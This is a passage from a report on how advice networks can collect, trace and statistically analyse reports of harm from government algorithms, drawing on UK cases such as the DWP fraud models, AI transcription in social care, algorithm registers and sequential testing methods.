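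The broad form is also difficult for reporters, who have to suspect both that an algorithm was involved and that it discriminated. AlgorithmWatch explains to visitors that a system may treat someone badly because of a combination of traits that nobody would think of as a group. Its invented example is female dog owners over 40 in one postal area. A woman in this group could describe what happened to her and what information she had given, but she could not know that she belonged to it.

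In the United States, the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub connects advocates instead of counting cases. Upturn, a technology research group, runs it with Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program. Upturn's *Case Study Library* describes past disputes over benefits technology and gives contact details for the advocates who fought them, so a lawyer in one state can call someone who has dealt with a similar system in another. The hub can help an organisation that has noticed a problem and does not know what to do next, but it will not show that a problem is growing.

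A new network with little money should probably start by collecting reports about one service. The3million can compare one quarter with the next because its reports all concern the same service. CPAG's broader approach works partly because its advice line gives it staff who know the law and a steady flow of cases.

### Caseworkers and social workers as reporters

Caseworkers can report on a system from outside, but staff who use it see things that clients never will. For example, a mother cannot object to a false sentence in a case note she has not read, but the social worker who signed the note could have caught the error.

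The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of transcription tools shows both the value and the weakness of such witnesses. The study covered 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Besides the invented reference to suicidal thoughts, social workers had found wrong names in drafts. Some drafts dwelt on the weather or a family's pets when they should have covered parents whose fights distressed their child. One social worker called the tool's language about children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

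Nobody in the study said that such errors remained in their own records, but several people were worried because they had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Unless the interviewees were unusually careful, some of their own records must also have contained errors. Checking habits varied widely. Some social workers read every line and saved no time, while others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system.

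Bruff said that nobody could tell how often errors occurred across the care system, because councils evaluated the tools separately and mostly for the time they saved. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, was more positive in the same webinar, saying that the tool had made records more detailed and accurate. His council requires staff to edit every note and asks first-line managers to check quality. He may be right about his own council, but he did not describe a count of errors. With 300 regular users, the council could count errors in a random sample of notes by checking them against the recordings, if it still has them.

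These accounts suggest asking staff "What did you have to correct this week?" Asking "Did you file a note with an error in it?" invites denial, particularly from people who carry full responsibility for their records. The first question is easier to answer, and the answer is just as useful for judging the tool. Staff should also be able to report what they find in older files without naming the colleague who wrote them. Where people distrust their managers, a union branch could collect these reports.

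Software can reduce the work. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects doctors' comments on an AI scribe, along with the scribe's text and the history of the doctors' edits, to find recurring errors that matter clinically, such as getting medicines wrong when patients take them on a schedule. A council could do the same with case notes, but it would have to interpret the edits carefully, because an unedited draft may mean that the tool was accurate or that nobody read it.

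### What a report should contain

Caseworkers usually see a system's effects before they know it exists. Participants at mySociety's roundtable described the first signs as an unexplained decision, a new administrative barrier or a small, specific drop in service quality. A reporting form that begins by asking which algorithm was at fault will miss most of these cases.

The following model form has eleven fields, of which only the first three and the last need to be compulsory.

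| Field | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| What happened, in plain words | The reporter knows the symptom and seldom the cause. Free text also leaves room for harms that nobody listed, such as a child's distress at being recorded |
| Public body and service | The reader can group cases from the same process even if nobody knows the name of the software |
| Dates of the event, the letter and the report | Many cases after one date may point to an update or a new source of data |
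| Exact wording and codes on the letter or screen | The same odd phrase in several letters suggests a shared template or rule |
| Signs that software was involved, with "don't know" as an answer | This keeps guesses apart from facts, and a reporter who knows nothing about software can still finish the form |
| Circumstances that may matter, such as pay dates, household, travel or a change of address | These often show what the affected people have in common |
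| Age, sex, disability, ethnicity or nationality (optional) | The analyst needs these to compare a group's share of reports with its reference share |
| Consequences, in money, days, debts, housing and health | The network can spot urgent cases and record effects that the public body's logs miss |
| Steps taken so far, and the result | This shows whether the official route works and, later, whether a correction has arrived |
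| What the client wants | The client may want her own case repaired, the rule changed or the system scrapped, and a form without this question hides the difference |
| Contact and permissions | The reader may need to ask a question, and must know how far the story may travel |

The sixth field would have mattered most in the child benefit case, because it would have recorded the journeys through Dublin Airport. Nobody could have listed "came home through Dublin" as an option beforehand, so this field needs free text as well as tick boxes.

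A shorter form is enough when the network already knows what problem it is looking for. The Massachusetts Law Reform Institute wanted to know how hard it was to reach the state's benefits agency (DTA) by phone. Its form, *Reaching DTA by phone*, asks when people called, what they were trying to do and what happened. It requires only a name and an account of the call, so an adviser can complete it while still on hold.

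### Consent, confidentiality and fear

The case belongs to the client, so the adviser should ask before passing it on. The consent form should ask about each use separately, because a client may want different things done with different parts of the story. A mother might let the network count her case and describe it in a briefing without her name, but refuse to let a journalist ring her. She might also want the department to know who she is because she hopes to get her money back. The network should explain that she can withdraw her case later, but that it cannot recall a briefing it has already published.

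Existing forms handle identity in different ways. CPAG accepts anonymous cases. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, makes all answers optional in its *Harm Report*. The Equal Rights Center asks for contact details in *Submit a Lead*, its form for reporting discrimination in the US, so that staff can follow up. It also warns that they may not answer everyone, which stops people from waiting for help that will not come.

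Anonymity protects the client but makes the report less useful, because the reader cannot ask for the missing date, tell whether two advisers have reported the same family, or find out later whether the payment resumed. As a compromise, the frontline organisation can keep the client's name and send the network a case number. The reader can then ask the adviser questions without learning who the client is.

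People may still be recognisable after their names are removed. The department's records probably include only one self-employed father of four who lives in a particular small town and flew to Italy in a particular week. Before publishing a case, the network can replace the town with a region and the date with a season. If the exact detail is needed to prove the fault, the network should ask the client again for permission to publish it.

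Fear stops some people from seeking advice or reporting harm. CPAG found early on that many families were afraid to seek advice because of the stigma attached to poverty. Some claimants may worry that a complaint will bring another investigation, and migrants who report eVisa faults depend on the Home Office for their right to live and work in the country. Such fears can suppress reports even if no official retaliates. Advisers can remove some of the risk by passing on cases without names, which is a good reason to collect reports through people whom clients already trust. The network can also record reprisals as a separate harm, for example when a new check follows soon after a complaint.

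Staff need protection too. A housing officer who reports her own council's software may break a confidentiality rule or annoy her manager. Before she writes anything, the network should tell her whether it will share her role, her employer or her words.

### Finding reporters and keeping them

The best time to invite a report is when the harm happens, and Dai and colleagues suggest putting the option directly into the system or into a follow-up message. A public body could print the address of an independent network on every letter about a stopped payment. An outside network cannot add these invitations itself, so it depends on advice lines, newsletters, partner charities and social media. Each channel reaches some people more easily than others, which affects the number of reports.

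Reporting also takes time that frontline organisations rarely have. If 85 advisers, the number in CPAG's early network, each sent two cases a month and spent ten minutes on each, they would spend about 28 hours a month in total. If the network's staff then spent twenty minutes reading and classifying each case and asking a question about it, they would need about 57 hours a month, or roughly a third of a full-time post. A long form would increase both figures. The network could reduce the burden by paying partner organisations for their time or by taking cases from records that advisers already keep.

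Advisers have less reason to keep submitting cases if nothing seems to come of them. One remedy is CPAG's monthly account of what it did with their cases, which also names the subjects it wants more evidence on. At the end of 2025, these were self-employed claimants, sanctions and budgeting on universal credit. Publishing interim results might encourage others to report the same thing, as Dai and colleagues note, but it could also create a feedback loop in which people report whatever is already on the list.

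### Who reads the reports, and when the network acts

CPAG's first two posts combined knowledge of policy and benefit law. A network that monitors automated systems also needs someone who understands software and data, perhaps for a few days a month. The lawyer will recognise an unlawful decision, and the technologist may notice that the system has made a rounding error or merged two records.

Readers should give each case a small number of codes from a written list and keep the original text. For example, a case might receive one code for the service, one for the apparent fault and one for the consequence. Two people should occasionally code the same batch separately. If one finds maladministration in a third of the cases and the other in half, they should clarify the definition before anyone publishes a percentage. When a new kind of fault turns up, readers can search the original texts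 for earlier examples.

Language models can help group hundreds of free-text reports, and older text-analysis methods have also worked on complaint data. A person still needs to read the reports, and may notice that two differently worded stories describe the same border. A charity should tell clients before it pastes their accounts into a commercial product.

Either a numerical threshold or a particular kind of case can trigger action. Setting the threshold requires statistical methods for telling a pattern from chance, but the network can decide in advance what to do when reports cross it. It might ask all its advisers for examples and request figures from the public body. A single case should be enough for a closer look if it reveals a fault that must affect others, such as a rule that contradicts a court judgment. A client who is about to lose her home needs a lawyer the same day, whether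 or not her case is part of a pattern.

A network benefits from having a regular recipient for its reports. A recipient with a legal duty to monitor the rights at issue cannot easily dismiss the reports as outside its remit. The3million sent five reports to the Independent Monitoring Authority, the statutory watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, between the authority's creation in 2021 and November 2022. According to the3million, the reports covered problems such as delays in the settlement scheme and the difficulty of keeping a digital status.

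### Money, and the case for a public observatory

Networks often fail for lack of money before anyone can tell whether they work. Dai and colleagues point out that foundations fund many outside audits and that many of the auditors disappear. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay, once attracted much praise but no longer exists. FairFare grew out of an earlier project called DriversSeat, but it is unclear whether anyone ever used DriversSeat's data.

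A gap in funding is especially damaging to these networks. A network that closes for a year loses its trained reporters and its record of the cases it receives in a normal month. When it reopens, nobody can tell whether forty cases about one letter is unusual. A two-year grant may cover little more than recruiting advisers and building up that record.

CPAG has kept its system going since 2013 by combining funders. In England and Wales, its current funders are the Legal Education Foundation and, through a joint grant, the National Lottery Community Fund and the Access to Justice Foundation. The Scottish branch uses a fund that the Corra Foundation manages for the Scottish Government. Public money does not have to compromise a network, because a devolved government can pay for evidence about a department in London with little embarrassment, though it might be more reluctant to fund evidence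 about its own benefits.

In *People Not Code*, an essay for the British Academy, Rachel Coldicutt proposes a permanent Digital Civil Society Observatory, a public body at arm's length from ministers. It would operate alongside the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Alan Turing Institute, each of which had received £100 million in direct government funding. The Treasury and the National Lottery Community Fund would each pay half of the observatory's costs. The observatory would watch for emerging harms, bring together research from across civil society and conduct its own detailed interviews. It would also pass a significant share of its money to the groups that supply the evidence.

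Coldicutt's argument rests on what foresight researchers call weak signals, early signs of a change that look trivial on their own. These might be a food bank's handwritten list or a remark from one youth worker to another, and they are usually lost because nobody records them. Her main example is the Gangs Violence Matrix, a London police database of people whom officers linked to gangs. Stafford Scott, a community activist, listened to young men who said that the police had wrongly linked them to gangs, and he told Amnesty International about the database. Amnesty's investigation led the data protection regulator to censure the police in 2018, and the police closed the database in 2022. Coldicutt concludes that finding such signals depends on luck unless a public body collects them.

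The proposal would solve several of the problems that defeat small networks. Permanent staff could preserve the records, and payments would compensate frontline groups for their time. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes the use of AI in government, would sponsor the observatory, and half the money would come from the Treasury, whose ministers also answer to Parliament for HMRC. If the observatory embarrassed them, they might cut its budget. Coldicutt also gives it no power to demand a department's records or require an answer. It could collect accounts from families who flew home through Dublin, but like the journalists, it would still have to ask HMRC how many other such families there were.

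## Linking a reported harm to a particular system

The parents who lost child benefit in 2025 could guess that HMRC had looked at travel records, because it asked them about their holidays. Most people get fewer clues. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) describes a parliamentary debate in January 2022 in which the MP Kate Osamor spoke about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria. The DWP had suspended their benefits while its Risk Review Team examined their claims, and Osamor could find little public information about the team. By the time she later asked for totals, the DWP had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221.

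An adviser helping one of these women could see that the money had stopped, but not whether an officer, a database match or a statistical model had singled out the claim. The right response depends on the cause. A campaign against a biased model will not help if the regulations are at fault. An appeal that blames one officer's mistake can restore her payment, but if software caused the error, it will keep making the same error in other people's claims.

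### A procedure for finding the cause

It is best to start from the decision rather than the software. The adviser, or an analyst at the monitoring network, lists the stages a claim passes through, such as application, calculation, fraud check and payment, and notes which systems act at each stage. This narrows down which systems could be responsible. For example, the DWP's Advances model scores requests for an advance, a loan that supports new claimants until their first payment, so it is unlikely to explain a benefit cut for someone who has been claiming for three years.

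The next step is to list the rival causes and what one would expect to see under each.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The law itself | Everyone in the same circumstances gets the same result, and the calculation is correct | Read the regulation and work out the claim by hand |
| Wrong data | The result would be right if the recorded facts were true | Compare the client's record with her payslips, tenancy agreement or tickets |
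| Staff error | Cases cluster in one office, or two officers decide the same facts differently | Compare offices and read the officers' notes |
| A rule in the software | The same facts give the same wrong result in every office | Find two clients who differ in one relevant fact |
| A statistical model | The public body checks some people and leaves others in similar circumstances alone | Compare the people it checked with a random sample |

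Then the analyst looks for an observation that fits only one of the possible causes, starting with whatever is easiest to check. More cases of the same kind may not help, because ten clients with the same wrong amount could fit most of the causes in the table. Comparing two clients who differ only in their pay date may be enough to identify the cause.

Computer Weekly's *Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system* describes a simple example from CPAG. The law allows some groups to claim universal credit up to a month in advance, but CPAG says the online system accepts no early claims. A client who loses money this way might blame the law or an unhelpful officer. But the regulations permit these claims and nobody can submit one online, which leaves the design of the software as the cause.

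Causes can also combine. In the child benefit checks, gaps in the travel data did far more damage because HMRC had postponed the employment check.

### What algorithm registers list

The UK's register contains the records that public bodies publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government published in November 2021. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) explained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for information rights, that a department must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions with public effect or deals directly with the public. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) lists a total of 125 records, 12 of them from the DWP. Public bodies had released all but nine of the 125 since the start of 2025.

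*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March. This is progress, but the commitment left out tools that departments had overlooked or introduced later, and it excluded the departments' associated public bodies. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part, so a council does not have to list the transcription tool its social workers use. mySociety points out that a register also won't capture staff who use a chatbot for drafting without telling anyone.

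The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 participating organisations. It listed 41 entries as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" algorithms and the rest as other algorithms. Coverage varies widely by city, with 69 published descriptions from Amsterdam and none from Maastricht.

In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated that the register contained only 2 percent of the government's impactful algorithms. The register has roughly doubled since then. Even if the true share was five times the estimate, most impactful algorithms are probably still missing. A document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, gives a firmer count for the tax authority, which had 84 impactful algorithms in mid-2025 and had published 35 entries, after combining some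 algorithms into a single description. The separate agency that pays benefits planned to publish its own entries in 2026.

The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) decided for the time being against a legal duty to register, but asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The quality of entries is also a problem. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) found that one city's entry for a welfare tool recorded its impact assessments as "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", with no findings.

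An entry is useful mainly because it gives the adviser the system's name, owner and purpose, which she can cite in her next request. If she finds no entry, she has learned very little.

### Contracts, impact assessments and freedom of information

An analyst can use a procurement notice to identify the supplier and to compare the contract date with the date when reports of harm began. Procurement notices will not reveal software that a public body built itself. The DWP's register entry for the Advances model lists no outside company, so a search of contracts would probably have missed it.

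A data protection impact assessment describes how an organisation will use personal data, the risks to the people concerned and the planned safeguards. It may be the most useful document for an adviser because it can show which databases are used to make a decision. Public bodies often do not publish these assessments, so outsiders have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives a public body 20 working days to reply.

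Currie and Spring collected 51 freedom of information requests about the DWP's fraud detection, made since 2018 through WhatDoTheyKnow, mySociety's public request site. The DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part, and the requests produced 44 internal documents. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the ICO, and others who asked for the same information without complaining did not get them. The sample leaves out requests made elsewhere, so organisations with lawyers may do better or worse than these figures suggest.

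It makes sense to search old requests before writing a new one. Requesters asked about "robots" or "AI based tools", copying terms from the press and official reports, while the DWP itself used "data matching", "machine learning" and "AI" almost interchangeably. A request can avoid these terms by asking about a stage of the decision, for example "Which automated checks can cause the Risk Review Team to open a review?" It should also be narrow enough to stay within the legal cost limit. In a case about the order in which the DWP moved people to universal credit, reported in Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*, a tribunal found that the DWP did hold more information about the algorithm, but that finding and supplying it would exceed that limit.

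### What clients can learn about their own cases

CPAG spent three years comparing universal credit's digital system with the law behind it. Its researchers read about 2,500 cases from the Early Warning System, sent about 50 freedom of information requests and interviewed 13 advisers and 28 claimants. They found that claimants routinely lack basic information about how the DWP calculated their payments.

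When the DWP changes an award, the claimant can see the new decision but not the old one, so she cannot compare them to find which figure changed. She also cannot easily tell whether the change came from a new rule or a wrong entry for her rent. If her claim ends and she makes another, the new online journal overwrites the old one, including messages she may need for a challenge. Advisers chose the cases, so the research cannot show how often this prevents someone from finding an error, and CPAG accepts that most people claim without problems. But the overwriting is part of the design, so it affects anyone who needs the earlier records.

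A claimant whose journal is missing can ask the helpline or make a *subject access request*, which entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her. If she appeals, the DWP has to prepare papers for the tribunal, and these can include a copy of the journal. An appeal can therefore produce evidence about a system as well as a decision on one claim, so a network should ask clients whether it may see the papers.

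Even a complete file may not show that a model was used. DWP officers who review a request for an advance do not learn that the model referred it, so their notes may not mention the model. A letter giving the reason for the check would help more. In November 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) told the Dutch parliament that when automated risk selection leads to a check and then a decision, the decision must mention the risk selection. But in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a response to a small study of public agencies, the ministry acknowledged that the agencies' decisions did not mention it. Interviewees also said that they did not keep the selections, in which case a later data request would find no record of them. Some agencies may not have recognised their own tools as risk selection.

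### What the DWP has disclosed about its fraud models

According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, the auditors' report on the DWP's accounts in July 2022 was the first confirmation that the department used machine learning against universal credit fraud, after many freedom of information requests had failed. Later requests revealed four more models in pilots, covering undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing costs and savings. They also showed that, as of 2023, the Risk Review Team used data matching but not modelling. The suspensions Osamor described therefore more likely resulted from a data match than from a model, though the team may have worked differently in 2022.

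The register entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains that the model learned from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. An officer reviews the requests the model rates as high-risk and decides whether to pay. Trendall counted 17 fields in which the DWP had withheld details, including the model's design, its training data and how often the DWP uses it. The last omission is odd because Big Brother Watch's *Welfare Data Watch* had put the number of people scored at around a million a year.

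The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is more useful for advisers. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their requests referred, but the share of their referrals in which officers confirmed fraud was only 0.58 times that of the younger group. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and officers confirmed fraud in about the same share of referrals for both groups, so requests from non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred. The DWP decided to retrain the model but kept using it. It could not test for bias by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions.

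The assessment also helps to rule out the model as the cause of a reported harm. Requests that the model referred and an officer approved took a median of one day longer to pay, so a three-week wait for an advance probably has another cause. The model led officers to reject only about 7,000 requests in three years, while the DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

A watchdog's inquiry shows how easily a reported harm can be matched to the wrong system. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) had heard that people of certain nationalities were more likely to have their universal credit suspended, and that machine learning was to blame. According to *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA inspected classified material at the DWP, satisfied itself that nationality was not a risk factor in the Advances model and closed the case.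 That assurance is compatible with the 2.27 ratio, because a model can use other facts that correlate with nationality. More importantly, the Advances model does not suspend existing claims. The published summary does not cover the Risk Review Team's data matching, so the original complaint may still be justified.

### Why the DWP withholds the rest

The DWP's main argument against disclosing details is that fraudsters who knew which facts raised a score could change their stories to avoid a check. The Dutch government accepts the same reason for leaving some algorithms or risk indicators out of its register, but expects the public body to be able to justify the omission.

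The First-tier Tribunal tested the argument most fully in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). Hurfurt, a researcher at Big Brother Watch, asked for the impact assessments of the DWP's risk and intelligence service in April 2022. He received redacted copies ten months later and appealed for the rest. The DWP described two large frauds to the tribunal, but in both the criminals had used false documents or stolen identities, and nothing suggested that they knew how the DWP processed data. The tribunal also criticised the assessments for explaining risks poorly and including much that did not belong in them, but it dismissed the appeal nearly four years after the request.

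The risk that disclosure will help fraudsters is real for exact indicators and thresholds, but much weaker for results. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that the DWP once refused to publish its fairness analysis because fraudsters might learn how the model worked. The DWP published a fairness assessment with detailed ratios in 2025 anyway. A requester can challenge a refusal under the Freedom of Information Act, but Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that there is no similar way to challenge a field left blank in the ATRS.

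### An invented case: five letters about housing support

Suppose a network receives five reports from four towns in May. Each client has lost her housing support after a letter citing "a change in your circumstances", though none has moved or had a pay rise. All five are under 35 and rent from a housing association that took over a smaller one in April. Four offices sent the letters, so one careless officer is unlikely to be the cause.

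Three possible causes remain: new regulations in April that reduced support for some tenants under 35, a program that compares claims with a monthly file from landlords, and a model that selects claims for review. The department's register lists both the program and the model.

If the regulations were responsible, similar tenants of other landlords would have lost support too. If the model was responsible, the clients' files should show that an officer reviewed each claim before the payment stopped. If a faulty match was responsible, it would affect this association's tenants regardless of age, and the department's records would show a false end date for their tenancies.

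The network first asks its advisers for comparisons. Two advisers each have a client under 35 with the same kind of tenancy but a different landlord, and both clients still receive full support. A third adviser finds a 58-year-old tenant of the association who got the same letter. These comparisons are strong evidence that the regulations are not the cause, but they don't rule out a model, which might also react to a change of landlord. The network therefore helps two of the five clients make subject access requests. Both files contain the entry "tenancy ended 31 March, source: landlord file", followed by an automatic stop and no review, which shows that the match was the cause in at least these two cases.

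The network still has to find out whether the data or the program was wrong. With a client's permission, it asks the association what data it sent. If the file gave a false end date, the association must correct it. If the file correctly listed the tenancy under a new number, the program wrongly treated the tenancy as ended when the old number disappeared, and the next landlord merger will cause the same harm. Either way, the network can ask the department how many other payments the program stopped that month for the same reason.

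### How much technical detail outsiders need

Participants at mySociety's roundtable disagreed about how much attention to give to how a system works. Focusing on its effects keeps the discussion on what happens to people, and a charity can do this without hiring a data scientist. Ombudsman staff at workshops run by de Troya and colleagues favoured this approach, and one thought the register gave only "the illusion of explanatory power". But technical information can show why errors occur, whether a system treats groups differently and who is responsible. CPAG wants the DWP to publish universal credit's source code partly because outsiders cannot otherwise judge the department's claims that a change would be too expensive.

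An investigation by Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, supports the case for gathering technical evidence. In 2021 it began working with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People towards a legal challenge to an algorithm that seemed to target disabled claimants. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports what they learned over three years: officers reviewed every case, could not see the risk scores and received a mixture of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, the algorithm was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people, and ended the case. Had it relied only on evidence of effects, it might have sued over the wrong system. The DWP's later figures for the Advances model are consistent with this conclusion, since applicants who reported an illness were only 0.37 times as likely as others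 to be referred. But Foxglove's reasoning has limits, because a model that chooses whom to check can burden one group with more checks even if officers make every final decision fairly.

The amount of detail needed depends on the aim. A client who wants her money back may need only her payslips and the regulation, and people could see why flights through Dublin confused HMRC without reading any code. Arguing that a system discriminates, or that it needs a particular repair, requires more detail, though often still not the code. For a rule engine, a network could write ten fictional claims and ask the department to run them. For a model, it could ask what officers found among people chosen at random, to compare with what they found among people the model flagged. The DWP already makes this comparison. Both approaches would test the system without revealing its threshold to fraudsters.

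## Telling a pattern from isolated cases

Two claimants' files can prove that a program wrongly stopped two payments, but not how many other payments it stopped or whether it affects some people more than others. A network can sometimes tell from the reports it holds whether the program affects some people more, but it needs outside information to learn how many payments were stopped.

### What reports cannot show

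The rate of harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number subject to the system. A department may disclose how many people are subject to the system, but nobody knows how many were harmed, because some of them stay silent. If 30 of 10,000 claimants report harm, the system could have harmed only those 30, or it could have harmed 3,000, of whom one in a hundred came forward.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in road crashes, distinguishes two ways a case can go unrecorded. The person may never seek help, or she may get help but nobody notifies the authorities. Both losses can be large. In the research it reviews, Scottish police had no record of 45 percent of the road casualties admitted to hospital, and in Hyderabad only 2.3 percent of non-fatal outpatient injuries were reported to the police. An advice network similarly misses claimants who never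 see an adviser and those whose adviser is too busy to fill in the form.

Researchers can estimate the total number of cases, including unreported ones, by comparing two lists. Suppose a charity has recorded 60 cases about one letter, MPs' offices have recorded 40, and 12 people appear on both lists. The charity has recorded 30 percent of the MPs' cases. If it has also recorded 30 percent of all cases, there are about 200 in total. This method, called capture-recapture, fails when people on one list are referred to the other. If MPs send constituents to the charity, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out people who would never approach either.

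Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to drug safety data, warns that analysts generally cannot use reports to calculate how common a side effect is or to rank drugs by risk. The exceptions are drugs with enough data on their use and vaccines with known background rates. Growth in reports is ambiguous too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that analysts cannot tell from a raw count whether a system is more harmful or more widely used.

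### Comparing shares

It is often easier to find out who is reporting than how many people are harmed. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether each group's share of the reports is more than β times its reference share, which is its share of everyone subject to the system. The network chooses β, which must be above 1 to detect over-representation. For a group with a reference share of 10 percent and β = 1.5, the test is whether the group files more than 15 percent of reports.

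Groups may overlap, so one report can count for women, for people under 25 and for women under 25. The network needs the reference share of each group, which it usually gets from the department. Census figures are a poor substitute because claimants differ from the general population.

A group can file too many reports because the system harms it more often or because its members are readier to report. The number of reports per person is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harmed person. Comparing the group with the average gives:

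share of reports ÷ reference share = relative risk × relative readiness to report

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group reports harm at most *b* times as readily as average, and its share of reports is at least β times its reference share, then its relative risk is at least β/*b*.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claimants belong to the group, and they filed 15 of the 100 reports. That is 15 reports per thousand people, compared with an average of 10, so the ratio is 1.5. If the group's members are 25 percent more likely than average to report a harm, *b* is 1.25. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, so the group suffers harm at least 20 percent more often than average.

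Readiness in this sense compares all reports, including mistaken ones, with actual harm, so a group that files many unfounded complaints has a high *b*. The network cannot work out *b* from the reports alone, so it has to assume a value and defend it. If *b* could be as large as β, the result is compatible with no extra harm.

### Why checking after every report misleads

A network receives reports one at a time and wants to detect a pattern as early as possible. An ordinary significance test is designed for an analyst who fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Used this way, with the usual 5 percent threshold, it gives a false alarm in one out of twenty cases where there is no pattern. An analyst who repeats the test after each report and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms more often, because each test is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur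 by chance.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates trials of a reading app that has no effect. Checking the results 100 times and stopping at the first "significant" one produced a false alarm in 37.6 percent of trials. Tests that allow for unlimited checking kept the figure near 2 percent, though they were slower to detect real effects. Comparing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. In a second simulation, 20 comparisons with no real differences produced at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time.

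Many people look at their results early. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues solve the problem with a test that works like a series of bets. In this analogy, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above 15 percent. Each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.85, and every other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share is exactly 15 percent, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so she breaks even on average. If the share is lower, she loses money on average.

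In a game like this, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long she plays. If it were higher, she could make a profit on average by quitting at £100, which is impossible when the odds give her no advantage. Because the limit covers the whole game, the analyst can check the result after every report and stop whenever she likes. If the gambler does reach £100, the most likely explanation is that the share is above 15 percent.

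Analysts usually add logarithms instead of multiplying money. After each report, the group's running total changes by

ln(1 + λ(x − βμ))

where μ is the reference share, x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not, and λ is the stake, a number from 0 to 1. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(number of groups ÷ false-alarm limit). Dividing the limit among the groups keeps the chance of any false alarm, across all groups and all looks, within that limit.

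### A worked example

Suppose a network monitors ten groups and accepts a 10 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. One group has a reference share of 10 percent but files 30 percent of the reports in the long run. The network sets β at 1.5 and keeps the stake at 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share the group must exceed | 1.5 × 10% | 15% |
| Change after a report from the group | ln 1.85 | +0.615 |
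| Change after any other report | ln 0.85 | −0.163 |
| Average change per report | 0.3 × 0.615 − 0.7 × 0.163 | about +0.071 |
| Level at which the alarm sounds | ln(10 ÷ 0.1) = ln 100 | 4.61 |
| Average number of reports needed | 4.61 ÷ 0.071 | about 65 |

Among the first 65 reports, 20 from the group would be just enough, because 20 × 0.615 − 45 × 0.163 is about 5.0. A network that receives ten reports a month about the system would typically wait six or seven months.

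The published test adjusts the stake, λ, after each report based on the earlier ones, because nobody knows the group's true share in advance. The fixed stake of 1 in this example happens to be nearly ideal, so a test that adjusts the stake would usually take somewhat longer.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues also offer a simpler method, the finite-sample Z-test. It raises an alarm when the number of reports from the group exceeds 15 percent of the total by a safety margin. The margin allows for repeated checking and for the most variable case, a group that files about half of all reports. After 210 reports, the network would expect 63 from the group. The threshold is also about 63, which is 15 percent of the total, or 31.5, plus a margin of roughly the same size. The Z-test therefore needs about 210 reports, more than three times as many as the betting test.

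With β = 1.25, the alarm means that the group's relative risk is at least 1.2. It shows that the group's share is above 15 percent, but not that it is 30 percent. The network can test the same reports again at a higher β without breaking the statistical guarantee. At β = 2, an alarm would mean a relative risk of at least 1.6, but the betting test would need around 160 reports to raise it, even with the best stake.

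### Results from vaccines and mortgages

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a rare side effect of COVID-19 vaccines that mainly affects young men. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies identified the group at risk. Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in the American vaccine database in the order they arrived, dividing people into 29 groups by age and sex.

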